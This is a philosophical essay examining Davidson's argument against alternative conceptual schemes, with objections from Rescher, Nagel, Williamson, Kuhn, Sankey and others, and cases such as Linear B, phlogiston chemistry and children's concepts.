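Someone might argue by small steps that a language could be untranslatable. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but the small losses add up so that Plutonian cannot be translated into English. Chains of dialects work a bit like this, since people in each village understand the next village but people at the two ends cannot understand each other. Davidson asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian. She might tell us so, but we would have only our own translation of her remark, and we would begin to wonder whether the word we took to mean "translate" really meant something else, such as "set to music".

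This is a fair question to ask about one odd remark from a stranger. But if we had talked to Saturnians for years about everything from recipes to tax law, and our translations had nearly always worked, we would have better grounds for trusting the translation than for doubting it.

### Can a language organize the world?

Believers in rival schemes can avoid the question of translation if they can say what a language does. They usually say that it relates to something outside all languages, such as nature or raw experience. Davidson calls this the dualism of scheme and content. This dualism goes beyond the ordinary idea that things might have been otherwise. P. F. Strawson said that we can imagine worlds very different from ours, and we do this by keeping our words and changing which sentences are true, as when we imagine a world where cats bark. Kuhn's idea that people with different concepts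 observe the same world, by contrast, requires something for those concepts to apply to.

Empiricism is the view that knowledge comes from experience. Davidson calls the dualism of scheme and content its third dogma because Quine had already rejected two others, including Carnap's sharp distinction between truths of meaning and truths of observation.

In the usual metaphors, according to Davidson, a conceptual scheme either organizes or fits something, which is either the world or experience.

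The first metaphor has a problem, because only something with parts can be organized. We can organize a closet by arranging the shirts and shoes in it, but we wouldn't know how to organize the closet itself while leaving them alone. If the speakers of another language arrange the same parts that we do, though, we can explain in our own words how their arrangement differs, just as we explain in English that Greek has separate words for light and dark blue. Goldberg reconstructs the problem as a contradiction in which the content must already have parts for the language to arrange, but must also have none, because the language was supposed to supply them.

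Experience is no easier to organize than the world. Stubbing a toe and hearing an oboe are experiences, but listing them already divides up experience in a familiar way. Davidson adds that a language has to deal with railways and mountains as well as sensations.

Unlike organizing a closet, dividing something up does not require that it already contain separate objects. A baker cuts a sheet of dough into biscuits that did not exist before, and oceanographers divide the Pacific by depth and temperature without moving any islands. Davidson's list of metaphors includes "divide up", but his joke about the closet does not really address it. He could answer that we understand two ways of cutting the same dough only because we can say where each cut runs, so we have a common way of describing both. This is a good answer if the question is what we can describe. But Sankey objects that Davidson simply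 assumes we must translate a language to find out how it classifies things. Someone who learned the language as a child does, by living among its speakers, would know how it classifies things without matching its sentences to English ones.

### From fitting to truth

The metaphor of fitting applies to whole sentences, because it is sentences that predict things. "There will be an eclipse on Tuesday" fits what we see on Tuesday or it doesn't. A theory can fit all the evidence collected so far and still be false, as "All swans are white" did before Europeans reached Australia. Davidson therefore considers the totality of possible evidence, past, present and future, and argues roughly as follows:

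1. A language embodies a conceptual scheme if it fits the totality of possible evidence.
2. For a theory to fit all possible evidence is just for it to be true.
3. People who share a scheme can disagree about details, so a scheme has to be only largely true.
4. A scheme differs from ours if we cannot translate it.
5. An alien scheme would therefore be "largely true but not translatable".
6. We do not understand truth, as applied to language, apart from translation.
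7. So we do not understand what an alien scheme would be.

The second step removes the thing that schemes were supposed to fit. For "My skin is warm" to be true, my skin only has to be warm. Davidson points out that we can explain the sentence's truth by mentioning skin and warmth, without adding a fact or an experience that the sentence has to match.

Goldberg raises the objection that Davidson discusses only two ways a scheme might relate to its content, and there may be others. For example, people use language to coordinate what they do, and neither "organize" nor "fit" describes this very well.

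### What does truth have to do with translation?

Davidson's reason for the sixth step comes from Tarski, who set a standard for theories of truth called Convention T. In Davidson's version, which assumes that we state the theory in English, it says:

*A theory of truth for a language L is satisfactory only if, for each sentence of L, it entails a statement of the form "s is true if and only if p". Here "s" stands for a description of the sentence. If L is English, "p" stands for the sentence itself, and if L is another language, "p" stands for its English translation.*

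For Spanish, the theory has to entail that "La nieve es blanca" is true if and only if snow is white. It can't just list such statements, since there is no end to the sentences of Spanish. But a few rules can generate as many as we like. Here is a theory for a tiny piece of the language:

- "Ana" refers to Ana, and "Luis" refers to Luis.
- "Duerme" is true of anyone who is asleep, and "canta" is true of anyone who is singing.
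- A name followed by a verb is true if and only if the verb is true of the person named.
- Adding "no" before the verb gives a sentence that is true if and only if the original is not.
- Two sentences joined by "y" are true if and only if both are true.

It follows that "Ana duerme y Luis no canta" is true if and only if Ana is asleep and Luis is not singing. Because "y" can join any number of sentences, the five rules cover infinitely many.

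Tarski's Convention T requires a translation of the sentence whose truth is being defined. Without that requirement, as Goldberg notes, it would be correct to say that "La nieve es blanca" is true if and only if grass is green, since snow is white and grass is green. But nobody would accept this as an account of what the sentence means. Davidson concludes that our best account of truth depends on translation into a language we know, and that there is little hope of a test for alien schemes that separates truth from translation.

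If nobody can translate Martian into English, then nobody can write a theory in English that satisfies Convention T for Martian. But Martian sentences could still be true. A Martian logician could write a theory of truth for Martian in Martian, where each sentence would serve as its own translation, just as "Snow is white" does when we write a theory for English in English. Tarski required a translation only into the language of the theory, which does not have to be a human language.

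Davidson could question whether the Martian's theory is about what *we* call truth. But we already apply our idea of truth to sentences we cannot translate. If an honest friend who reads Hungarian hands you a letter and says that everything in it is true, you understand her. Perhaps you understand her only because someone, such as your friend, could translate the letter. But then truth requires only that *somebody* can understand the letter, which is less than Davidson requires. Davidson also says that Convention T suggests, although it cannot state, a feature common to the concepts of truth for all languages. If we grasp that feature at all, we have some idea of truth beyond truth in English.

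Convention T shows that we could not state the truth conditions of an untranslatable sentence in English, because stating them in the way the convention requires would amount to translating the sentence. A further argument would be needed to show that no one could speak a language made up of such sentences.

### Rescher's reply: what is the language for?

In "Conceptual Schemes" (1980), Nicholas Rescher answered Davidson by making function and interpretation, rather than translation, the test of a language. On this view, an activity can be a language because its speakers use it to do what we do with ours, such as inform, ask and warn, even if we cannot match their sentences with our own. Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, reports Rescher's complaint that translatability is an outside requirement that believers in alternative schemes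 do not have to accept. Wang also reports Davidson's answer that the requirement comes from the believers' own metaphors, since fitting leads to truth and truth leads to translation. This answer relies on the argument from Convention T, so it is weak if that argument is weak.

We often recognise a language before we can translate it. Sankey mentions codes that nobody has broken and travellers who recognise the local speech without understanding it. The Linear B tablets from Crete and mainland Greece are a good example. In the 1940s the classicist Alice Kober showed that some words on the tablets changed their endings in regular ways, as Latin nouns do. Scholars therefore knew something about the language's grammar before Michael Ventris deciphered the script in 1952.

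A defender of Davidson could reply that Linear B was translatable all along, since it turned out to be an early form of Greek. Scholars also had good reason to think that the marks were writing, because humans had made them on tablets that looked like accounts. We would have much less evidence with aliens. If we call an alien's noise a warning, we are already interpreting her, because we are saying that she believes there is a danger and intends others to know about it.

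Rescher can accept this, because he wanted interpretation to be the test. The remaining dispute is about how much interpretation we need and whether it amounts to translation. Imagine his ocean-floor creatures make a burst of clicks and then move away from a vent that soon erupts. "The vent is going to erupt" might be a rough translation of the clicks. But suppose they also exchange long series of clicks after a false alarm, and then change the way they monitor the vent. We might be fairly sure they were arguing about what had gone wrong, yet never be able to translate any step of the argument. If all their speech were like this, we would have good evidence of a language we could not translate.

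Quine, whose metaphors were among Davidson's main targets, seems to have seen no need for a sharp line between translatable and untranslatable languages. In a reply published in 1981, which Wang quotes, he said he would be content to speak of "a language awkward or baffling to translate" instead of a very alien conceptual scheme. Some languages are more awkward to translate than others, and Quine's wording leaves open how awkward a language could be.

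### The charge of verificationism

Few philosophers now accept verificationism, the doctrine that a claim has no meaning unless there is some way to test it. Hofweber (2018) points out in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* that nobody can know whether the number of grains of sand on earth on 18 February 1923 was odd or even, but we can easily understand either possibility.

Critics say that Davidson relies on the doctrine without admitting it. He argues that we could have no test for a wholly untranslatable language and concludes that the idea makes no sense. Course notes from Georgetown University, *Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes*, suggest that he confuses having reason to believe that people speak a language with their speaking one. Sankey similarly distinguishes a test for recognising a language from an account of what a language is. A fever may lead a doctor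 to suspect malaria, but malaria is an infection with a parasite, and people had it long before anyone could test for it. In the same way, we might know what a language is without being able to recognise every case.

The best reply is that language differs from sand and malaria because meaning has to be public. Goldberg quotes Davidson's later statement that "public availability is a constitutive aspect of language", and Davidson's view that there is nothing more to what speakers mean than a suitably equipped observer could learn. Money is similar. A metal disc is not money if nobody could ever know to accept it, whereas a lump of gold on the seabed is gold even if nobody could find it. Someone can therefore hold that meaning must be public without being a verificationist about sand.

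This reply seems reasonable, but it requires only that a language's own speakers can understand it, just as money needs to circulate only among the people who use it. If Martian children learn Martian from their parents, then the meanings of Martian words are public on Mars. Humans may be unable to learn them, just as a person born deaf may be unable to learn birdsong by listening. The public nature of meaning therefore counts against the supposed argument in the gas cloud, which no possible observer could recognise, but not against a Martian language that only Martians can understand.

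### Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson makes reality depend on the human mind. Edward (2009) gives a careful account of the objection in *Nagel on Conceivability*. Nagel is criticizing the view that we, or people with minds like ours, could conceive of whatever exists. He says this view "seems crazily self-important", given how small a part of the universe we are. As a counterexample, he describes people whose mental age stays at nine all their lives. We understand things they never could, so there might be beings who understand things we never could.

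To extend Nagel's example, suppose that people of this kind were the only inhabitants of a planet, and that one of them found a simple version of Davidson's argument. He would say that fitting all the evidence is just being true, that he understands truth only through translation into a language he knows, and that it therefore makes no sense to speak of truths his people could not express. Yet the laws of quantum theory would hold on his planet too. If the argument leads him to a false conclusion, we should not trust it in our own case without a reason to think we are in a better position.

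In Davidson's defence, Edward points out that Nagel never discusses Davidson's appeal to Tarski. Edward also thinks that Nagel has only explained why Davidson's conclusion is hard to believe, and has not found a mistake in the argument. That is fair, but Nagel's example of the philosopher on the planet of nine-year-olds does give us some reason to think there is a mistake.

Edward's other defence uses a game of chess. A player resigns, and a child who knows the rules asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they demonstrate on the board. The child knows every word of the explanation but still can't follow it, and tests suggest the child never will. A language can therefore express a truth that some of its speakers can never grasp. So Davidson can agree with Nagel that superior beings might know things we could never understand, and still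 hold that our language could express those things.

Truths can be beyond us in this way just because they are too long. Hofweber's example is a complete list of the distances between all the grains of sand on earth. With about 10²⁴ grains, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ distances, and reading them out at one per second would take about 10³⁰ times the age of the universe. Each entry is easy to say, and only a lack of time and memory keeps us from saying them all. Hofweber calls such facts "de facto ineffable". A fact is "completely ineffable" if we could not think or state it even with unlimited time and memory.

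The truths that escape Nagel's nine-year-olds may be too complicated for them, or the nine-year-olds may lack the concepts. Mathematics offers Davidson some support. Calculus depends on the idea of a limit, which a young child seems to lack, but we can define it in simple words. A sequence of numbers has the limit zero if, for every distance you choose, however small, all the numbers after some point in the sequence are closer to zero than that. The difficulty lies in putting the words together. Outside mathematics, such definitions are much harder to find. Nobody has a very good definition of "embarrassment" in terms that a person who had never felt it would understand. Edward's defence works if a superior being's concepts are complicated arrangements of ours, and we have no guarantee that they would be.

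### When translation works in only one direction

Davidson says in a parenthesis that he will neglect possible asymmetries, where speakers of one language could translate another but not the other way round. We might expect such an asymmetry between us and a much more capable mind.

Tarski's own work contains a clear case of partial untranslatability. It involves a language in which we can talk only about whole numbers, addition and multiplication. If we give each of its sentences a number, some statements about numbers also serve as statements about sentences. Tarski proved that no formula in the language picks out exactly the numbers of its true sentences. With such a formula, we could construct a sentence that amounts to "This sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not true. Defining truth for this language therefore requires a richer one. Everything in the poorer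 language translates into the richer one, but the richer language's phrase "true sentence of arithmetic" has no translation back.

*Schemes and Rudiments* argues that universal translation between languages is incompatible with how languages are acquired and evolve. A small child's "more juice" translates easily into adult English, but a mortgage contract can't be translated into the language of a two-year-old. The child can learn the richer language, so the example leaves open whether any language is permanently beyond our understanding.

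Timothy Williamson described a more extreme asymmetry in 1987. He imagined Martians who are far more intelligent than we are, just as we are far more intelligent than cats. They speak fluent English as well as Martian, and they tell us that only the duller Martian expressions have English equivalents. *Untranslatable Languages* (Mantykoski 2006) reports the example and defends Davidson against it.

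Translation fails only partly in Williamson's example, since the duller expressions do have equivalents. The general reason is that translation works in both directions. If a Martian sentence means the same as "Snow is white", either translates the other. So if the Martians can put everything we say into Martian, at least that part of their language has translations in ours, and their language cannot be wholly untranslatable for us.

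Translation could still fail totally if the Martians understand us without translating. They might be bilingual like Kuhn's historian, with two languages whose sentences never match. They could then tell us about Martian in English. Davidson's reply to the Saturnian example would be much less effective against this case, because the Martians would be speaking to us fluently in our own language.

We could also test what they told us. Suppose two Martians each examine a different half of a broken machine. They talk in Martian for ten minutes, and then each makes repairs that depend on the condition of the half the other saw. They explain in English that they disagreed at first and that one of them was mistaken, but after many attempts they find no English sentence that means the same as anything they said. We would then have evidence that Martian carries information and that its speakers can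 be right or wrong in it, as well as evidence that it does not translate into English. Contrary to what Davidson says, the evidence that it does not translate would not invalidate the rest.

Mantykoski offers two replies on Davidson's behalf. The first is that Martian is translatable in principle, because the Martians could add their words to English. "Hausdorff space", a term from topology, is an English expression even though many English speakers will never understand it. The second is that we would fail to grasp Martian concepts only because we were not clever enough. Mantykoski distinguishes intelligence, which comes in degrees, from rationality, which all language users share.

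But if English can borrow any word from any language, then the claim that every language translates into English is nearly empty. Suppose the Martians add the verb "flet" to our dictionaries. We could then write that "Comets flet" is true if and only if comets flet. That would satisfy the wording of Convention T, but we still wouldn't know what "flet" means, whereas at least some humans understand "Hausdorff space". Mantykoski also says that we could learn any Martian concept in principle, even if most of them were too hard for us in practice. To support this, we would need to know something about the limits of human learning, which Davidson's argument does not address.

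Mantykoski's point about unfamiliar senses is more convincing. A difference in senses need not permanently prevent translation, as long as the difference affects what people can do. For example, a community of colour-blind people might use the word "gred" for both red and green things. They can't see the difference, but they would notice that some visitors are unusually good at finding strawberries among leaves. They could conclude that there are two colours and build instruments to distinguish them.

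The other reply is that if the Martians are as far above us as we are above cats, they have a "superlanguage" instead of a language. It would express what Mantykoski calls "supertruths" instead of truths. This saves Davidson's conclusion, but it settles the question by deciding what to call a language, which Davidson had refused to do. People who wonder whether a mind could have thoughts beyond our reach will want to know about superlanguages too.

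Such thoughts might be about things near us. *Ineffable facts deep ignorance and the sub algebra hypothesis part 2* (2017), on the Blog of the APA, describes a squirrel on the window sill of an unemployment office in Athens. The squirrel cannot represent the fact that there is an economic crisis in Greece, although the evidence is all around it. We might likewise be surrounded by facts we cannot represent.

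Hofweber (2018), in *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, suggests why we might see no sign of the facts we can't represent, even if there are many. On his hypothesis, the facts we can represent form a sub-algebra, which is a part of a larger system that is closed under the system's operations. For example, someone who knew only even numbers could add and multiply them forever without reaching an odd one. Similarly, if we use "and", "or" and "not" to combine facts we can represent, we get only more facts we can represent. Hofweber thinks this should make us humble about metaphysics, which tries to describe reality as a whole, but not about ordinary inquiry.

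These arguments do not establish that there are any facts beyond us. Hofweber thinks they depend on a hidden assumption, which we have good but not conclusive reason to reject. Filcheva (2017), in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, argues that it is incoherent to suppose there are truths whose form humans could not represent. Her conclusion about form does not by itself rule out a Martian truth with the same form as "Comets are icy" but a predicate we could never learn. But she also thinks we should not describe what is beyond us as facts or truths.

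The bilingual Martians are easy to recognise as thinkers because they can talk to us in English. Suppose instead that they study us as a biologist studies geese. They can predict our movements and know what our sounds are for, but they never speak to us. We would then have to judge from their behaviour whether they think. If we saw them exchange sounds and then repair machines together, we might still conclude that the sounds were a language, even though we could not ask them.

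## How different can another mind's concepts be if we can partly translate them?

Williamson's Martians can put their duller thoughts into English, so translation between their language and ours fails only in part. We should probably expect the same with any mind we manage to talk to. In the last few pages of his paper, Davidson argues that even then we could never judge another mind's concepts to be radically different from ours. This challenges believers in alien concepts, who might otherwise hope to use the part of a language we can translate as a comparison for the rest.

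### Working out meaning and belief together

Suppose you are staying with people whose language nobody has studied. From a speaker's tone, nods and later conduct, you can often tell that she accepts a sentence as true before you have any idea what it means. Davidson, following Quine, starts radical interpretation from this evidence alone, whereas David Lewis starts from all the physical facts about the speaker.

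The evidence is hard to use because whether people accept a sentence depends on both what it means and what they believe. If you know only that two numbers add up to ten, you can't work out either one. When your friend called a ketch a yawl, you solved a similar problem by assuming that he could see the boat as well as you could, and you shared the rest of your language with him. Davidson thinks an interpreter who shares no language with the speaker has to make similar assumptions about nearly everything.

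Suppose a fisherman says "gavo" on some mornings and shakes his head at the word on others. You look for something you believe is true on the mornings when he accepts the word and false on the mornings when he rejects it. If the incoming tide fits, you guess that "gavo" is true if and only if the tide is coming in. You do the same for hundreds of other sentences and look for words that recur, until you have a theory like the one for Ana and Luis in Spanish. Then you correct the theory. If he once said "gavo" in thick fog while the tide was going out, you can assume the fog misled him. Davidson's policy is to find as much agreement as possible, subject to simplicity, guesses about the speaker's upbringing, and what we know about how people make mistakes.

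This policy is the principle of charity, and Davidson says that it "is forced on us". If the fisherman might be wrong about everything, "gavo" could just as well mean that the moon is made of brass, which he believes on some mornings and doubts on others, and no observation would count against any translation. To understand other people, we have to "count them right in most matters". Davidson thinks it makes no sense to worry that charity could lead us into massive error, because until we have matched the speaker's sentences with ours, there are no mistakes to make. Charity still leaves room for disagreement, but you could blame the fog only because you already had a good idea of what "gavo" meant.

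An interpreter who relies on charity can still mistranslate. Perhaps "gavo" means that the sea spirits are arriving, and the fisherman's parents taught him that the spirits come in with the tide. An interpreter who doesn't believe in spirits will find more agreement by translating the word as a remark about the tide. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed that we should instead attribute to speakers the beliefs that would be reasonable in their circumstances, even if we think those beliefs are false. Davidson partly does this by allowing for a speaker's upbringing.

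### A word that almost means "round"

In a simple example of a translation that nearly works, you show a speaker ten objects and ask whether each is a "zorb". She says yes to six.

| Objects | Her answer | Correct answer if "zorb" means "round" | Correct answer if "zorb" means "round, or square and wet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five round objects, some wet and some dry | yes | yes | yes |
| One wet square tile | yes | no | yes |
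| Two dry square tiles | no | no | no |
| One wet triangular tile and one dry one | no | no | no |

Translating "zorb" as "round" fits nine of her ten answers, and translating it as "round, or square and wet" fits all ten. If the first translation is right, she made a mistake about the wet tile, but if the second is right, she made no mistakes and has a concept that English speakers don't ordinarily use.

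The perfect fit does not show that she has the unusual concept, because some English description would have fitted any answers she gave. There are 1,024 ways to divide ten objects into zorbs and non-zorbs, and we can describe each one in English, if only by listing the objects. An interpreter who always chose the perfect fit would never find anyone mistaken, so charitable interpretation has to allow for simplicity and for errors we can explain. She may have misjudged the tile, for example, because it was shiny with water and she saw it from an awkward angle.

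Simplicity does not settle the question either. "Round" is shorter than "square and wet" in English, but her language may have one short word for things that are square and wet and none for round things. As with "grue", whether a concept looks gerrymandered depends on the vocabulary we start with.

Suppose she goes on to call twenty more wet squares zorbs, all in good light. A slip is now very unlikely, but we can still say that "zorb" means "round" if we give her a strange belief, such as that water invisibly makes square things round. We could test this by seeing whether she expects a wet tile to roll. If she does, and is surprised when it doesn't, she probably believed that it was round. If she never expects it to roll, the different concept looks more likely.

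Davidson says that when others think differently from us, "no general principle, or appeal to evidence, can force us to decide" whether they differ from us in their beliefs or in their concepts. This is right if "force" is meant strictly. Someone who insists that "zorb" means "round" can explain away the speaker's failure to expect rolling by attributing another odd belief to the speaker, perhaps that water is sticky. But a person can also keep believing that the earth is flat by adding odd beliefs about light and gravity, and we don't usually conclude that the evidence leaves the earth's shape open.

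In some cases, though, there may be nothing more to find out about whether people differ in their concepts or their opinions. In 1818 a New York jury decided that whale oil was fish oil, which the law required an official to inspect for a fee. The jurors may have had a false belief about whales, or they may have used "fish" for anything that swims in the sea and has fins. A juror who knew that whales breathe air and suckle their young, and still called them fish, could accept either description. This case supports Davidson's view that we can't draw a clear line between a difference in concepts and a difference in opinion.

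In other cases a little conversation helps a great deal. In *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* (1988), the psychologist Susan Carey tells of a mother who asked her four-year-old son whether pigeons have baby pigeons. He said yes, and added dogs, cows and cats. When she asked about worms, he thought for a long time and answered that worms have short worms. He explained that babies are small, helpless creatures that need bigger ones to look after them, and that small worms are no more helpless than big ones. When his mother asked if he could think of short worms as babies, he said that you could, but you might as well call small rocks baby rocks. His explanations make it much more likely that he had a different concept of a baby, whereas from his first answer about worms alone, we might have guessed that he was wrong about how they reproduce.

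### What exactly does Davidson conclude?

Davidson concludes that, given how interpretation works, we could never have good grounds for thinking that other people have "concepts or beliefs radically different from our own". But he thinks it would also be wrong to conclude that all speakers share one conceptual scheme, because if we can't make sense of saying that schemes differ, we can't make sense of saying that they are the same.

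The conclusion combines two points. Charity limits how much we can find others to differ from us. The blurred line between belief and meaning affects how we describe the differences we find, but it does little to limit how different a mind could be, so that limit has to come from charity. Even if we can't say whether the zorb speaker's oddity lies in her concepts or in her beliefs, the oddity could still be large.

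Charity also often gives us a reason to find a difference in concepts, as it did with the friend's "yawl". Carey describes a similar case from science. Heat and temperature are different quantities. If you mix a cup of water at 80 degrees Fahrenheit with a cup at 100, the amounts of heat add up, but the mixture is at 90 degrees, not 180. The members of a seventeenth-century academy in Florence, the first group to study heat systematically, seem to have had a single concept that covered both.

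Marianne Wiser and Carey looked at how the Florentines used their concept, to distinguish it from the belief that heat and temperature always rise and fall together. The Florentines never measured the two quantities separately or tried to find out how one depends on the other. Someone who had both concepts could at least have asked whether the quantities always go together. The Florentines wrote about a single "degree of heat", which a modern reader has to understand as temperature in some passages and as amount of heat in others. If we insisted that they meant temperature throughout, we would have to treat sensible people as badly confused.

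### Too many translations, or none?

Davidson's argument can look like a version of Quine's thesis that translation is indeterminate, which Quine set out in *Word and Object* (1960). Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "undetached rabbit part" fits the same occasions, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts attached to it. The linguist might point to the ear and then to the foot, and ask if this is the same gavagai as that. A yes seems to support "rabbit", since the ear and the foot are different parts of one rabbit. But the linguist has assumed that a phrase in the question means "is the same as". If it means "belongs with", yes would also be the correct answer for "undetached rabbit part".

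Quine thought that with enough adjustments of this kind, we could write two complete translation manuals that both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, yet give incompatible translations of the same sentences. He thought there was no further fact about which manual was correct. Davidson largely agreed. According to a passage quoted in *A Defense of Derangement*, he thought that indeterminacy shows that "certain apparent distinctions are not significant". Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers give different numbers for the same room, but neither number is more correct than the other.

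Quine's thesis is about several translations that all work, while Davidson's argument about partial failure is about what to say when our best translation doesn't fit everything. If Quine is right, even a translation that works perfectly would not show that aliens divide the world as we do, since another manual would fit their speech just as well but interpret their words as referring to stranger objects. Davidson would answer that there is no hidden difference for us to miss. This is hard to accept in our own case, because most of us feel sure that we mean rabbits by "rabbit".

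Kuhn drew the opposite lesson from Quine's arguments. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he suggests that instead of infinitely many translations "there are often none at all". Quine had assumed that anything people can say in one language they can also say in any other, and Kuhn saw no good reason to believe it. Kindi (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation*, recalls that in 1970 Kuhn still advised scientists who could not understand each other to "become translators". He later realised that Quine's imaginary linguist was really learning a language. *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (1993) describes an intermediate stage when Kuhn likened incommensurability to Quine's indeterminacy, before he settled on the view that translation fails in limited areas.

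### Phlogiston and oxygen

Kuhn's best-known example of such an area comes from eighteenth-century chemistry. Many chemists then believed that things burn because they contain phlogiston, and that burning is its release into the air. Sankey's *Translation Failure Between Theories* presents phlogiston theory and the oxygen theory that replaced it almost as mirror images. In the table below, a calx is the powdery substance that remains after a metal is heated in air.

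| What people observed | Phlogiston theory | Oxygen theory |
|---|---|---|
| Wood burns | The wood releases phlogiston into the air | The wood combines with oxygen from the air |
| A heated metal turns into a calx | The metal loses its phlogiston | The metal combines with oxygen |
| A calx heated with charcoal turns back into metal | The calx takes phlogiston from the charcoal | The calx gives up its oxygen |
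| A flame goes out in a closed jar | The air can't absorb any more phlogiston | There is too little oxygen left |

In the 1770s Joseph Priestley used a burning lens to heat the red calx of mercury. He obtained mercury and a gas in which flames burned unusually well. According to his theory, a calx became a metal by taking in phlogiston, so he inferred that this calx had taken phlogiston out of the air. Air without phlogiston could absorb more of it from a burning object, which explained the bright flames. Priestley called the gas "dephlogisticated air". Antoine Lavoisier learned from him how to make it, and later named it oxygen.

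In 1978 the philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed translating Priestley's term "dephlogisticated air" one use at a time. When Priestley wrote about the gas he had collected in his vessels, he was referring to oxygen, so we can translate it as "oxygen". When he used the term for whatever remains after phlogiston has left the air, it referred to nothing, because there is no phlogiston. Carey notes that in other places the best match is air enriched with oxygen. Translating case by case lets us say which of Priestley's statements were true. For example, he was right that flames burn brightly in dephlogisticated air, because they burn brightly in oxygen.

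Kuhn replied that Kitcher's method would produce "a disjointed text". A phlogiston chemist could have written, "A candle burns brightly in dephlogisticated air, because dephlogisticated air can absorb so much of the phlogiston that the candle gives off." Kitcher's method turns this into something like, "A candle burns brightly in oxygen, because air that has lost a certain non-existent substance can absorb so much of that substance." The original explained why the candle burns brightly, but the translation does not, because oxygen and the air that has lost this substance now look like two unrelated things. It mattered to Priestley that he was using one term for one kind of substance.

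Sankey makes the same point by comparing "dephlogisticated air" with an ambiguous word. A French translator must render "bank" as *rive* for the side of a river and as *banque* for the place that holds money, but this loses nothing because the English word has two unrelated meanings. "Dephlogisticated air" had only one meaning. Priestley thought the gas in his vessels was air without phlogiston, and translating the phrase in two different ways loses that thought.

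A translator could keep Priestley's words and explain them in a preface, but it would have to explain a whole group of terms together. Phlogiston was a "principle", a basic constituent that gives a body certain properties, and modern chemistry has no such concept. "Element" also meant something different, since phlogiston chemists counted air as an element and metals as compounds. Kuhn held that readers of such a preface learn part of an old language and so no longer need a translation.

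Most people who have studied physics learned some concepts this way. Kuhn points out that for young children and followers of Aristotle, a thrown ball is the standard case of forced motion, while a falling stone moves without any force. For Newton, a force acts in both cases, and only motion at a steady speed in a straight line needs none. Students learn this by watching demonstrations and measuring forces with a spring balance, not from a definition, and they learn "force" and "mass" together with the laws that connect them. Kuhn still remembered a lecture in which a block of ice sliding across a sheet of glass helped him give up his earlier idea of force.

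Kuhn's reply to Kitcher seems right, but it weakens Davidson's argument less than it might appear to. Davidson allowed that translation can break down in places, provided that the breakdown is "local enough" for the successful translation around it to make it intelligible. Priestley and Lavoisier agreed about mercury, candles, lenses and glass vessels, and Lavoisier could repeat Priestley's experiment. A historian relies on this agreement to describe their concepts. Kuhn also shared the assumption that, with enough imagination and effort, a speaker of one language can come to understand anything people can say in another. He did not argue for it, and he had human languages in mind.

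The phlogiston case is harder to reconcile with the principle of charity. Sankey objects that maximising agreement is a bad way to interpret scientific theories, since so many have been badly wrong. He adds that someone who learns a language directly from its speakers can apply charity without translating. This second objection is stronger, at least as a guide to what interpretation requires, since charity could then be unavoidable even where translation is impossible.

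Davidson can answer the objection about false theories more easily. A chemist who is wrong about phlogiston can still be right about thousands of everyday things, and we can explain why an intelligent person who watched wood burn down to a little ash would think something had left it. The theory was also partly right. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) argues that it correctly described some of the world's causal structure, and that some of its central terms can count as referring to real things. For example, phlogiston chemists were right that burning and turning a metal into a calx are the same sort of process, and that a calx can be turned back into metal.

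### Alternative schemes without untranslatable languages

Conceptual differences could remain even where translation succeeds, as they would with people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen". *In defence of a Dogma* makes this objection with counterexamples from Davidson's own work. As Wang summarises the point, there can be alternative conceptual schemes even within one language. For example, an English-speaking botanist groups tomatoes with grapes because both are berries. An English-speaking cook groups them with onions because both go into sauces, and each can explain their grouping to the other.

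A defender of Davidson can answer that his argument was never aimed at such cases. He was attacking only the idea that schemes differ when their languages can't be translated into each other, and he readily admitted that languages can differ in what they express easily. This is a fair reading of his paper and clears him of a simple mistake, but it also makes his conclusion less significant than it sounded. If only untranslatable schemes count as different, his argument doesn't rule out a mind that sorts the whole world into categories like zorbs, provided that we could write out their definitions. Such a mind might notice, expect and care about very different things from us.

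Wang makes a more ambitious criticism, that Davidson attacked only one notion of a conceptual scheme, on which a scheme is a language with a set of sentences that its speakers hold true. Two schemes then differ when speakers of one accept many sentences that speakers of the other reject. Wang thinks the most interesting conflicts are not like this. He imagines a Chinese physician who says that an excess of yin in a person's spleen makes it painful. (In traditional Chinese medicine, disease comes from an imbalance between yin and yang.) According to Wang, a Western physician would not call this false, but would wonder what the point of saying it was, because she couldn't see how it could be either true or false.

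If Wang is right, the principle of charity can't be applied in such cases. It requires the interpreter to match sentences the speaker holds true with sentences she holds true herself, and here she has none that match. Wang infers that the two schemes share no truths to begin with, and that Davidson's argument about partial failure therefore has no basis.

That inference goes too far. Both physicians know that the patient is in pain, roughly where it hurts, and whether he felt better after treatment. An interpreter would start with these shared truths. The Western physician also may not have to withhold judgment about the yin. After reading a textbook of Chinese medicine, she might well say that the claim is false because nothing in the body matches the book's description of yin, just as we now say it is false that burning wood releases phlogiston. She may have been bewildered at first only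 because she hadn't yet learned what the words mean.

Wang thinks that all human cultures share some basic concepts, such as those of space, time, oneself, and lasting objects, and that different schemes build on these in different ways. An interpreter could use these shared concepts to make sense of the differences, much as Davidson requires. Wang and Davidson would still disagree about whether to call the results different schemes. But Wang thinks we have the basic concepts because of our evolutionary history, and that a different history might have given us others. His reason for expecting a Chinese and a Western physician to share basic concepts therefore gives us little reason to expect that we would share them with an alien.

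### How much agreement is enough?

The principle of charity requires us to count others right in most matters, but "most" is hard to define. Someone who believes there is a cat on the mat also believes that there is an animal on the mat, that the mat is not bare, and that fewer than two hundred cats are sitting on it. Nobody has a good way of counting beliefs, so it is not clear what would make more than half of them true. Davidson also says, more loosely, that meaningful disagreement depends on "some foundation" in agreement, which can be much less than agreement on most matters.

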